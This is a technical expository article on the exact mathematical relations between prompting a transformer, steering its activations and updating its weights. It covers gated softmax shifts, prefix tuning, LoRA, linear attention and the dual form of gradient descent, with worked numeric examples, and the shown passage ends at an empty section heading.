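# Formal equivalences between attending to a prompt and shifting activations or weights

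## Attention, steering and four meanings of "equivalent"

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. People mostly control it by prompting, which means placing instructions, documents or worked examples before the text they want it to process. They can also use activation steering, which adds a vector to the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer, or fine-tuning, which changes the stored weights that produce those numbers.

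The three methods look unrelated, but several research groups have found exact formulas that connect them. For a given input, a prompt has the same effect as one particular added vector, or one particular small change to the weights. There is still some reason to doubt that engineers could use prompts and steering vectors interchangeably. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) notes that steering methods often do worse than prompts. Whether the formulas justify swapping one for the other depends on what "equivalent" means in each formula, which in turn depends on the parts of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

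### One token through one block

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. The explanation below uses the version that is now most common, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*.

The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector of $d$ numbers, 512 in the original transformer. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in small models and 96 or more in large ones, and each block revises every token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, or activation. After the last block, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

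Take one token, call it the query token, and write $h$ for its hidden state as it enters a block. The block first normalizes $h$: it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. Call the result $x$. A weight matrix, fixed since training, turns $x$ into a query vector $q = W_Q x$. Two further matrices give every token $j$ a key vector $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$. In a left-to-right model the query token can attend to itself and to the tokens before it. For each of these the block computes a score, and then converts the scores into weights:

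$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The second formula is the softmax, which makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The attention output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, and one more matrix brings it back to length $d$:

$$a = W_O \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

A token's key determines how much weight the token gets, and its value determines what it contributes. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first token is a one-word instruction and we delete it, the other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27. The instruction therefore added its own value to the sum and reduced the weight on the other tokens. The share of attention that goes to the context, here the instruction's 0.67, is called the gate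 and written $\lambda$. The next section derives the formula that splits attention into this share and the rest.

Real blocks run several of these computations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, and $W_O$ combines the heads' outputs. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each with vectors of 64 numbers.

The block then adds the attention output to the hidden state it started from, $u = h + a$. This addition is the residual connection. Jurafsky and Martin picture the whole path as a "residual stream", one running vector per token to which each component adds something. A second normalization turns $u$ into $z$, and $z$ goes into the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feedforward layer):

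$$h' = u + W_2\,\phi(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$$

The function $\phi$ is a simple nonlinearity, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are biases, constants that the layer adds regardless of its input. The MLP's first weight matrix, $W_1$, multiplies the vector that attention has altered, so a rank-one change in $W_1$ can replace a change in that vector. A later section derives the formula for this.

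Attention is the only component of the block that takes input from other tokens; the MLP processes each token separately. Within one block, a prompt therefore affects the query token only through a single vector, $a$. The exact formulas all depend on this.

Some details vary between models. The 2017 transformer normalized after each component instead of before it. Google's Gemma models differ more, as Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. Gemma's normalization rescales the vector without subtracting the mean, its MLP has two first-layer matrices instead of one, and it has no biases. The missing biases matter because $b_2$ is the obvious place to store a constant vector.

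### What prompting, steering and fine-tuning change

Prompting adds tokens without changing any weights. Each added token has its own key and value at every layer, and later tokens can attend to it. Here, "context" means these added tokens, as distinct from the text that the model processes both with and without them for comparison. If the context consists of worked examples and the model gets better at the task because of them, researchers call this in-context learning.

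One can measure a context's effect by running the same text with and without it and subtracting the activations. The difference for one query token at one layer is the context shift. Heyman and Vandeputte use this subtraction to write prompting as a form of steering, and they distinguish two versions of it. The first subtracts a run without the prompt, which gives the effect accumulated over all the layers so far. The second gives the layer its input from the prompted run and replaces only the prompt tokens, which isolates that layer's contribution.

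Activation steering usually replaces $h$ with $h + c\,r$, where $r$ is the steering vector and $c$ is a number that sets its strength. A common way to get $r$ is to run the model on texts that show some trait and on texts that lack it, average the hidden states in each group, and take the difference. A constant steering vector has the same direction and strength at every query token, while context shifts can vary in both. If the steering vector may also vary freely from token to token, "prompting is a kind of steering" is true by definition. If the vector has to stay fixed, the claim could be false, because the shifts at all tokens would need the same direction and, as Heyman and Vandeputte spell out, the same length.

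Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of a task, usually by gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, write one step as

$$\Theta_1 = \Theta_0 - \eta\, \nabla_{\Theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(M_{\Theta_0}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

$\Theta_0$ stands for the weights before the step. The loss $J$ measures how far the model's output on example $x_i$ is from the right answer $y_i$. The gradient $\nabla$ is the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. After enough steps, the model should do the task without any examples in its prompt. The new weights stay fixed for every later input.

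Engineers can also edit weights directly. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) calls this model editing and treats it as a line of research parallel to steering. The two overlap. For example, adding a fixed vector to the bias $b_2$ edits a weight and also steers the hidden state by a constant vector at that layer.

### Low-rank and rank-one matrices

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a separate copy of the model for each task. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compares methods that train fewer parameters, many of which train less than 1% as many. Prefix tuning trains a set of key and value vectors that are placed in front of the input. An ordinary prompt also supplies such vectors, but the model computes them from words. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrix and trains a low-rank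 matrix that is added to it.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can take. A rank-one matrix has just one. It is the outer product of two vectors, a column times a row:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by an input $(x_1, x_2)$ gives $(3x_1 + x_2)$ times $(1, 2)$. The row $(3, 1)$ measures how much of one input direction is present, and the column $(1, 2)$ sets the direction of the output. For example, $(1, 0)$ gives $(3, 6)$, $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 2)$, and $(1, -3)$ gives $(0, 0)$.

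A matrix of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such products. A rank-8 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes about 65,000 numbers, while the full matrix has 16.8 million.

The small example also shows how a rank-one update differs from a steering vector. For the input $(1, 0)$, adding the matrix above to a weight matrix has the same effect as adding the constant vector $(3, 6)$ to that weight matrix's output. For the input $(0, 1)$, the vector still adds $(3, 6)$, but the matrix adds only $(1, 2)$.

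### Four claims under one word

Cognitive science has long had terms for this kind of ambiguity. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, recount a distinction that Zenon Pylyshyn drew in the 1980s: two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm built from the same basic operations. Work on prompts and weights needs a finer scale, partly because some of its best-known results fall short of weak equivalence. From weakest to strongest, "equivalent" can claim:

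1. Single-token match: the output is the same for one query token. For example, someone deletes the instruction "Answer in French", and a weight change computed for the last word of one question restores the exact next-word probabilities at that word.
2. Fixed replacement: one unchanging vector or weight change gives the same output for every query token. For example, a single saved vector produces, on any question, the answers that "Answer in French" would have produced.
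3. Same mechanism: the model carries out the same computation inside. For example, the heads that switch the answer to French under the steering vector are the heads that switch it under the instruction.
4. Same learning procedure: the model follows the steps of a learning method such as gradient descent on a task loss. For example, with ten house sales in its prompt, the model prices an eleventh house by taking steps that reduce its squared error on the ten.

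The sections that follow state which of the four each result reaches.

Most confusion is between the single-token match and the fixed replacement. A single-token match means that for every query token there is a weight change that works, but the change may differ from token to token. A fixed replacement is a single weight change that works for every query token, which is a much stronger claim. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves the weaker one. Its update depends on the query token, and the formula contains the attention output with the context present, so one has to run the prompt before computing its replacement. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore recompute their weight changes for each token the model generates. They also point out that infinitely many weight changes would produce the same output. In the 2-by-2 case, for example, any matrix with $(3,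 6)$ as its first column sends $(1, 0)$ to $(3, 6)$.

A fixed replacement corresponds to what computer scientists call functional equivalence, meaning the same output for every input. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks this as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, and the single-token match is weaker still. Shen and colleagues apply the same standard to in-context learning. They count a training method as equivalent only if a model with the weights it produces from the examples gives the same output as the prompted model on every test input. They call this "algorithmic equivalence", though the definition refers only to outputs.

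Some results fall between the two. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) study when shifting the hidden state of an existing token has the same effect on one attention head's output as appending a prompt token. Under a condition on the weight matrices, an exact shift exists for any single query token. If the rest of the context is fixed, the same shift is also exact for the family of query tokens whose query vectors differ from the original only in directions perpendicular to one or two particular key directions. Outside this family the match may fail, but the error is at most a constant times the distance from the family. The result therefore covers more than a single query token, but only for one head at one layer, not for a whole model's output.

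Even a fixed replacement that reproduced the outputs perfectly would not show that the mechanism is the same. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain whose outputs follow identical probabilities when one sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay. No number of such trials can distinguish them, but recording a single interior unit does so at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. He, Wu and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which units carried the answer, they replaced the activations of chosen units with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match. Two units were enough in ten networks, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. These networks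 are tiny, but six language models of the GPT-2 type showed a similar spread on a grammatical task. Dherin and colleagues make no claim about mechanism for their own identity, and describe the weight update as part of a different computation that the hardware never performs.

The claim about learning also specifies which computation takes place. Fitting a line to points by many small gradient steps can give the same line as a direct formula, but only the first method is gradient descent. A formula shaped like a gradient step is weak evidence for the claim because, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, any sequence of weight changes $G_1, G_2, \dots$ can be written that way if one can choose a different loss for each step. For step $i$, the loss $-\mathrm{trace}(G_i^{\top} W)/\eta$ always works. The claim has content only when the loss measures error on the task.

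It also matters which models the claim covers. Shen and colleagues separate two hypotheses that earlier papers had conflated. The first is that some transformer weights exist for which in-context learning is gradient descent on a given task. The second is that in-context learning is gradient descent for whatever weights ordinary pretraining produces, on any well-defined task. Constructing weights by hand can prove the first hypothesis and show what the architecture can express, but the second needs evidence from pretrained models.

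## Exact algebra: the context's share of attention as a gated shift

The simplest exact formula holds for any weights, hand-built or pretrained, because it only regroups the terms of the softmax. He et al. derived it in 2021 for prefix tuning, where the prefix consists of trained key and value vectors, but it also covers ordinary prompts. In a left-to-right model, a prompt at the start of the text cannot attend to anything later, so its keys and values at every layer don't depend on what follows, and it can be treated as a prefix. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* for models in which the input keeps the same position numbers when the prefix replaces the prompt. On a three-layer test model, the prompt and the matching prefix gave the same output to within rounding error.

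### Splitting the softmax

Take one head at one layer, and one query token with query vector $q$. Leave out the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which changes nothing in the argument. Let $P$ be the prefix tokens and $X$ the input tokens, including the query token itself. With the prefix in place, the head outputs

$$o = \frac{\sum_{j\in P} e^{q\cdot k_j}\, v_j + \sum_{j\in X} e^{q\cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_{j\in P} e^{q\cdot k_j} + \sum_{j\in X} e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

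Give the two sums in the denominator names:

$$Z_P = \sum_{j\in P} e^{q\cdot k_j}, \qquad Z_X = \sum_{j\in X} e^{q\cdot k_j}$$

Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, call such a sum the attention mass of a block of tokens. Now suppose the head could attend to only one of the two blocks. Its outputs would be

$$o_P = \frac{1}{Z_P}\sum_{j\in P} e^{q\cdot k_j}\, v_j, \qquad o_X = \frac{1}{Z_X}\sum_{j\in X} e^{q\cdot k_j}\, v_j$$

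Each sum in the numerator of $o$ is therefore a mass times an output, $Z_P\,o_P$ or $Z_X\,o_X$. Substituting these gives

$$o = \frac{Z_P\, o_P + Z_X\, o_X}{Z_P + Z_X} = (1-\lambda)\, o_X + \lambda\, o_P, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_P + Z_X}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the gate, the share of attention that goes to the prefix. Rearranging once more gives

$$o = o_X + \lambda\,(o_P - o_X)$$

Since $o_X$ is what the head would output without the prefix, the second term is the context shift for this head. The output lies a fraction $\lambda$ of the way along the line from $o_X$ to $o_P$.

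He et al. write $h$ for $o_X$ and $\Delta h$ for $o_P$, so in their notation the result is $h + \lambda(\Delta h - h)$. Their $h$ is a head's output, not the hidden state. Their $\Delta h$ is the point that the output moves towards, and the actual change is $\lambda(\Delta h - h)$.

Li and colleagues state the same fact more generally. For a fixed query, the total mass and the weighted sum of values both add up as tokens join the context, and only the final division is nonlinear. A prefix therefore affects the head only through its mass $Z_P$ and its own output $o_P$, both functions of the query. Anything that reproduces both functions can replace the prefix for any input.

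Zweiger and colleagues use this to shrink the stored keys and values of long documents. They keep a small subset of the keys and fit new values so that the short block matches the long one's output and mass on a set of sample queries. The mass needs a separate correction because, for a query of all zeros, every exponential equals 1, so a block of 1,000 tokens has a mass of 1,000 and a block of 20 has a mass of 20. They therefore add a fitted constant to the score of each remaining key, which lets it carry the mass of many removed keys. On some datasets the method shortened the stored context fifty-fold with little loss of quality. *The KV-Surgeon* (2026), another method for compacting stored contexts, describes how matching only the output moves attention from the compacted block to its neighbors, even when the block's own output is perfect.

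So a fixed object can sometimes replace a long context across many query tokens. However, the replacement here is a shorter prefix that still competes for attention inside the softmax, whereas a steering vector has no attention mass and does not depend on the query.

### A worked example

A head with two-dimensional vectors is enough to show how the shift varies. The input is one token with key $(0,0)$ and value $(4,0)$, and the prefix is one token with key $(\ln 3, 0)$ and value $(0,4)$. Without the prefix, the head outputs $(4,0)$ for every query.

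For the query $(1,0)$, the input token's score is 0 and its mass is $e^0 = 1$. The prefix token's score is $\ln 3$ and its mass is 3. The gate is therefore $3/(3+1) = 3/4$, and the shift is $\tfrac34\,[(0,4)-(4,0)] = (-3,3)$. Two other queries give smaller gates:

| Query | Prefix mass | Input mass | Gate | Output | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | $(1,3)$ | $(-3,3)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | $(2,2)$ | $(-2,2)$ |
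| $(-1,0)$ | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | $(3,1)$ | $(-1,1)$ |

All three shifts point in the same direction, but the first is three times as long as the last. A constant steering vector of $(-2,2)$ would be exact for the second query, too weak for the first and too strong for the third. Steering along one direction with a separate strength for each token could match all three. Heyman and Vandeputte propose this method as a closer imitation of prompting.

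Now add a second prefix token with key $(0,\ln 3)$ and value $(0,-4)$. For the query $(1,0)$, the prefix tokens have masses of 3 and 1 and the input token still has 1, so the gate is $4/5$. The prefix's own output is $[3\,(0,4) + 1\,(0,-4)]/4 = (0,2)$, and the shift is

$$\tfrac45\,[(0,2)-(4,0)] = (-3.2,\ 1.6)$$

For the query $(0,1)$, the two prefix tokens swap masses. The gate is again $4/5$, but the prefix's output is $(0,-2)$ and the shift is $(-3.2,-1.6)$. The shifts for the two queries have the same length but different directions, so no single direction fits both at any choice of strengths. Their average, $(-3.2, 0)$, is off by 1.6 in the second coordinate for each query.

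Even a one-token prefix can shift the outputs for different queries in different directions if the input has several tokens with different values, because $o_X$ then also varies with the query.

In Zhu and Zhu's proofs, each additional prompt token can add a new key direction, which shrinks the set of query tokens for which a single shift of an existing token's hidden state stays exact. When they tested this in the attention computations of actual models, adding prompt tokens generally made the match less accurate.

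### What sets the gate

The ratio $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ equals $Z_P/Z_X$. The mass $Z_P$ depends on the prefix and the query, and $Z_X$ depends on the input and the query. The same instruction can therefore have a large gate at one token and a small one at the next, and editing the rest of the text also changes its gate. In the example, nine copies of the input token would have a total mass of 9, which would lower the gate for the query $(1,0)$ from $3/4$ to $3/12$.

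The same dilution happens as a conversation gets longer. If all scores were equal, a prefix of $m$ tokens followed by $t$ others would have a gate of $m/(m+t)$. For a 50-token instruction, that is one half after 50 further tokens and one twentieth after 950. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) starts from this $1/t$ decline to build a theory of how a prompt's influence on a model fades. Real scores vary, so the formula is only a reference case.

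The gate also suggests a direct way to strengthen an instruction. Adding a constant $b$ to the score of every prompt token multiplies $Z_P$ by $e^b$ and leaves $o_P$ unchanged. Xiang tried a boost that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Models followed their instructions more closely, but they became slightly worse at predicting text and started to echo the instructions. In conversations with several turns, a constant boost of the same average size worked as well as the growing one. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) had earlier proposed split-softmax, which also raises attention to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). It gave a better trade-off between stability and performance than two alternatives.

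The gate can be small but never zero, because exponentials are always positive. Li and colleagues point out that prefix tuning therefore has no neutral setting. Every prefix changes the head's output on some inputs, unless the head's value and output matrices multiply to zero.

Within a layer, the prefix multiplies every input token's attention weight by the same factor, $1-\lambda$, so the ratios between those weights don't change. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) use this fact in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* to derive limits on what prefixes can do.

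### One head and one layer

A layer has many heads, and each has its own gate. Write $W_O^{(i)}$ for the part of the output matrix that acts on head $i$. If the layer receives the same input vectors with and without the prefix, its attention output changes by

$$a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, W_O^{(i)}\,(o_{P,i} - o_{X,i})$$

Even if each head shifted in its own fixed direction, as in the first example, the layer's total shift could change direction from token to token, because the gates would mix the heads' shifts in different proportions.

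The condition about equal inputs is the more serious limit. It holds at the lowest layer if the positions stay the same. Above that, each layer computes its queries, keys and values from hidden states of the input tokens that the prompt has already changed. The split remains exact at every layer of the prompted run, but above the lowest layer $o_X$ is no longer what the model would have computed without the prompt.

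Of the two subtractions that Heyman and Vandeputte distinguish, the split therefore matches the one that isolates a single layer's contribution.

A prompt can reach a query token by two routes. In the direct route, the query token attends to the prompt. In the other, which Xiang calls relay, it attends to tokens after the prompt that have already absorbed information from it. The gate measures only the direct route. Xiang separates the routes experimentally by running a model on two different prompts followed by the same text and tracking how fast the difference between the hidden states fades. Xiang fits this difference to a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$, and the $\alpha$ computed from both routes together was within 0.06 of the measured one at every layer and stage of training. Relay was strong in untrained networks, and training suppressed it after about a billion tokens. A prompt may therefore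 still matter when the gate is small. A large gate can also overstate the prompt's influence, since some tokens attract attention while carrying hardly any information.

Zweiger and colleagues encountered the same dependence between layers. Compacting an early layer slightly changes the queries in later ones, so they compact the layers in order and collect fresh queries each time. This gave small but consistent improvements. The improvements were probably small because their short prefix already approximated the original closely, whereas deleting a prompt altogether is a much bigger change.

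The split supports only one of the four meanings of "equivalent", the single-token match, and only for the attention output of one layer. Adding the right shift at every layer and every input token would reproduce the whole model's output, but calculating those shifts requires the prompt's keys and values and the queries from the prompted run.

### Prefixes, adapters and LoRA

He et al. wanted the formula for a different purpose, to explain how several fine-tuning methods were related. These methods train only a small number of parameters, and by 2021 nobody had a clear account of the connections between them. One of them, the adapter, is a small two-matrix network that engineers insert after a layer. It compresses the layer's output to $r$ numbers, applies a nonlinearity, expands the result back to full size and adds it to the original output.

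The split shows that a prefix has nearly the same form. Stack the $l$ prefix keys as the rows of a matrix $K_P$ and the prefix values as the columns of a matrix $V_P$. Then the prefix's own output is

$$o_P = V_P\,\mathrm{softmax}(K_P W_Q\, x)$$

This also compresses a vector to $l$ numbers, applies a nonlinearity and expands the result. In the comparison below, $x$ is the input of the component that a method modifies, $y$ is that component's original output, and $\Delta y$ is the vector the method computes.

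| Method | $\Delta y$ | Computed from | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | $V_P\,\mathrm{softmax}(K_P W_Q x)$ | input, separately in each head | $(1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,\Delta y$ |
| Adapter | $W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{down}}\, y)$ | output | $y + \Delta y$ |
| LoRA | $W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}\, x$ | input | $y + s\,\Delta y$, with $s$ constant |

Prefix tuning and LoRA run in parallel with the component they modify, while a standard adapter runs after it. Of the three, only prefix tuning reduces the original output as it adds something new. LoRA has no nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so engineers can merge it into the stored weights.

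The number of prefix vectors, $l$, limits what the prefix can add, much as rank limits a LoRA update. For any query, $o_P$ is a combination of the same $l$ value vectors, so it stays in the space they span. The full shift is not limited to that space because it also contains $-\lambda\,o_X$, which depends on the input's values. Prefix tuning also benefits from working inside each head, where the output space is smaller. The original transformer has 512-dimensional vectors and eight heads, so 64 prefix vectors can span a head's output space, while an adapter on the combined output would need a width of 512. The two methods train the same number of parameters when $l$ equals the adapter's width $r$.

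He and colleagues then tested which of these differences mattered by summarizing news articles with BART and translating English into Romanian with mBART, its multilingual version. ROUGE-2 scores a summary by the two-word sequences it shares with a reference summary, and BLEU scores translations in a similar way. A prefix of 200 vectors scored 20.46 ROUGE-2 and 35.6 BLEU, compared with 21.94 and 37.3 for full fine-tuning.

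An adapter at the MLP scored higher when placed in parallel, so that it read the MLP's input instead of its output. ROUGE-2 rose from 19.98 to 20.66 and BLEU from 35.6 to 36.4. Modifying the MLP also beat modifying attention in nearly every comparison, except when very few parameters were trained. With 0.1% as many trained parameters as full fine-tuning, a 30-vector prefix scored 35.2 BLEU, and a parallel adapter on the combined attention output scored 33.7. Giving that adapter a separate part for each head raised its score to 35.3, so the prefix's advantage probably came from working per head and not from the softmax.

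One test removed the gate, replacing $(1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,\Delta y$ with $y + \Delta y$. The score fell only from 35.2 to 34.9 BLEU. The prefix vectors were trained without the gate and could adjust to its absence, but the keys and values of a written instruction come from its words, so the gate may matter more when one replaces an ordinary prompt.

The best design combined a 30-vector prefix at attention with a larger, scaled parallel adapter at the MLP. It trained 6.7% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and performed about as well, scoring 21.90 ROUGE-2 and 37.5 BLEU. These experiments compare what several kinds of module can learn from thousands of examples, but they don't test whether a module can reproduce the effect of a given prompt.

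*Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that performance improved as the prefix grew to 200 vectors for summarization and 10 for turning tables into text, then dropped slightly. Junxian He and colleagues saw a similar plateau. The rank limit cannot explain these results, because a longer prefix only relaxes it.

### Taking the prefix out of the softmax

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefix tuning does badly on modern language models because the gate creates a trade-off. A prefix that is long compared with the input takes attention away from the input, while a short prefix has little influence.

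An earlier design, LLaMA-Adapter, had already removed the competition. As *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) describes it, the method applies one softmax to the prefix and another to the input, and multiplies the prefix part by a learned gate. The head then outputs

$$o = o_X + \tanh(g)\, o_P$$

Training starts with $g = 0$, which leaves the model unchanged; an ordinary prefix has no setting that does this. The added vector still depends on the query through $o_P$, but its strength no longer depends on the query or the amount of other text.

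PrefixMemory-Tuning goes further. Wang and colleagues first replace the variable gate with a constant. Next they approximate the exponential $e^{q\cdot k}$ by a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. This lets them collect all the prefix keys and values into one matrix, which no longer depends on the query. Finally they drop the denominator and train the matrix, $M$, directly:

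$$o = o_X + M^{\top}\phi(q)$$

The PrefixMemory-Tuning experiments used one training example per class from three classification datasets, with LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the models. Averaged over the six model-dataset pairs, PrefixMemory-Tuning's accuracy was 29.4 percentage points higher than prefix tuning's and 8.1 points higher than LoRA's. On the BigBench tasks with LLaMA2, prefix tuning got 21.3%, LoRA 67.4% and PrefixMemory-Tuning 71.2%.

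The result shows that a module outside the softmax can work well, but it is weaker evidence about why prefix tuning fails, because the new method makes two changes at once. It removes the competition for attention, and it replaces a short list of vectors with a freely trained matrix. Wang and colleagues found that the vectors $M$ adds vary along many more directions than those a prefix adds, which suggests that the second change matters.

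By contrast, *PHBA* (2026) describes an attention method for long texts that keeps some tokens exactly and stores others as compressed states. It computes attention over each part separately, then merges the results, weighting each by its attention mass. This gives exactly the result of one softmax over both parts, so each query token can divide its attention between exact and compressed text without an outside weight.

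The fixed weight matrix $M$ replaces a prefix for every query token. Wang and colleagues had to train it because $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$ only approximates the exponential in softmax attention. Linear attention has no exponential to approximate, so one can compute such a matrix directly from the context.

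## Exact algebra: linear attention as a stored weight matrix

Linear attention weights each token by the plain dot product of its key with the query. In the simplest version there is no exponential and no division by a total, so the head's output is a sum of terms $v_j (k_j^\top q)$. Moving the brackets turns each term into a matrix times the query:

$$o = \sum_j v_j\,(k_j^\top q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q$$

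The matrix on the right is a sum of outer products, one per token, and the query does not appear in it. With context tokens $P$ and input tokens $X$, as before, it splits into two parts:

$$o = (M_X + M_P)\,q, \qquad M_P = \sum_{j\in P} v_j k_j^\top$$

Anyone who has computed $M_P$ can delete the context and still get the head's exact output for every query.

The matrix is fixed, but the context shift $M_P\,q$ is not. Suppose the context has two tokens, with keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and values $(0,4)$ and $(0,-4)$. Then

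$$M_P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 4 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the query $(1,0)$ gives a shift of $(0,4)$, the query $(0,1)$ gives $(0,-4)$, and the query $(1,1)$ gives no shift at all. One weight matrix is exact for all three queries, while any constant steering vector is wrong for at least two of them. So even here, where a fixed replacement exists, it is a weight edit and not a vector.

There is also no gate, so the context adds its own term without changing $M_X\,q$. The context has no effect on a query perpendicular to all the context's keys.

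### The dual form

The same change of brackets connects attention to training. Take a linear layer $y = Wx$ somewhere in a network and train it by gradient descent. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is an outer product, the gradient at the layer's output times the layer's input. The step for training input $x_t$ therefore adds $e_t x_t^\top$ to the weights, where the error signal $e_t = -\eta\,\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial y_t$ is the output gradient times the negative step size. After $T$ training inputs, the layer maps a new input $x$ to

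$$W x = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t x_t^\top\Big)x = W_0 x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(x_t^\top x)$$

The last sum, called the dual form, is linear attention with the error signals as values, the training inputs as keys and the new input as the query. It holds for any differentiable loss and any number of steps. It also holds for every linear layer in a deep network, because backpropagation computes error signals for each layer.

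Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer found the equivalence in 1964 for the perceptron, an early neural network with a single output. The equivalence later appeared in textbooks on support vector machines. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) wrote it for whole weight matrices in terms of keys and values, and they say that the mathematics is not new.

A layer with a single weight is enough to check the numbers. It should learn to turn 1 into 3 and 2 into 6, so the ideal weight is 3. Start from $W_0 = 0$, use half the squared error, summed over both examples, and take one step of size 0.1. The layer predicts 0 for both examples, so the error signals are $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ and $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$. The new weight is

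$$W = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 2 = 1.5$$

and for $x = 3$ the layer predicts 4.5, halfway to the correct answer of 9. Linear attention over the same pairs has keys 1 and 2, values 0.3 and 0.6, and query 3. Its weights are $1\times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$, and its output is $3 \times 0.3 + 6 \times 0.6 = 4.5$.

Irie and colleagues used the dual form to see which training examples a network draws on. They trained a small classifier on handwritten digits, recorded the 384,000 inputs that each layer received during training, and added up the attention weights for each digit. When the classifier was right, the digit with the largest total matched its answer 75% of the time at the first layer and 85% at the last. The match is imperfect partly because the totals omit the error signals, which also affect the output.

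They then trained a network first on digits and then on pictures of clothing. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%, although every digit example was still in the sum. The clothing examples had been added to the same sum, and they also received large attention weights when the input was a digit. The same interference can occur in a matrix built from a context.

### Fast weights

Linear attention had a predecessor in the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks in which one part, the slow network, writes the weights of another, the fast network. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that the two are formally equivalent. The slow network consists of the stored matrices that produce queries, keys and values. For each new token it changes the fast matrix and then applies it:

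$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = W_t\, q_t$$

A transformer with linear attention can therefore process a text token by token and store one matrix of constant size per head, instead of a growing list of keys and values. With 64-dimensional keys and values, the matrix has 4,096 numbers, as many as there are in the keys and values of 32 tokens.

The constant size also limits what the matrix can hold. Only 64 keys of length 64 can be mutually perpendicular, and with more than that, a query that matches one key also retrieves parts of other values. Schlag and colleagues replaced the plain addition with a delta rule, which first subtracts what the matrix already returns for the new key:

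$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

In the two-example regression, the first write gives a weight of 0.3. The second adds $0.1 \times (6 - 0.6) \times 2 = 1.08$, for a total of 1.38 instead of 1.5. These updates are gradient descent on the squared error, one example at a time.

Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that a transformer without the softmax still stores every key and value but computes only what the fixed-size matrix could. The softmax makes the longer memory useful by letting the transformer pick out one item sharply from many. In practice, the basic linear transformer performs much worse than the softmax version, though better update rules help.

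### Converting a context into weights

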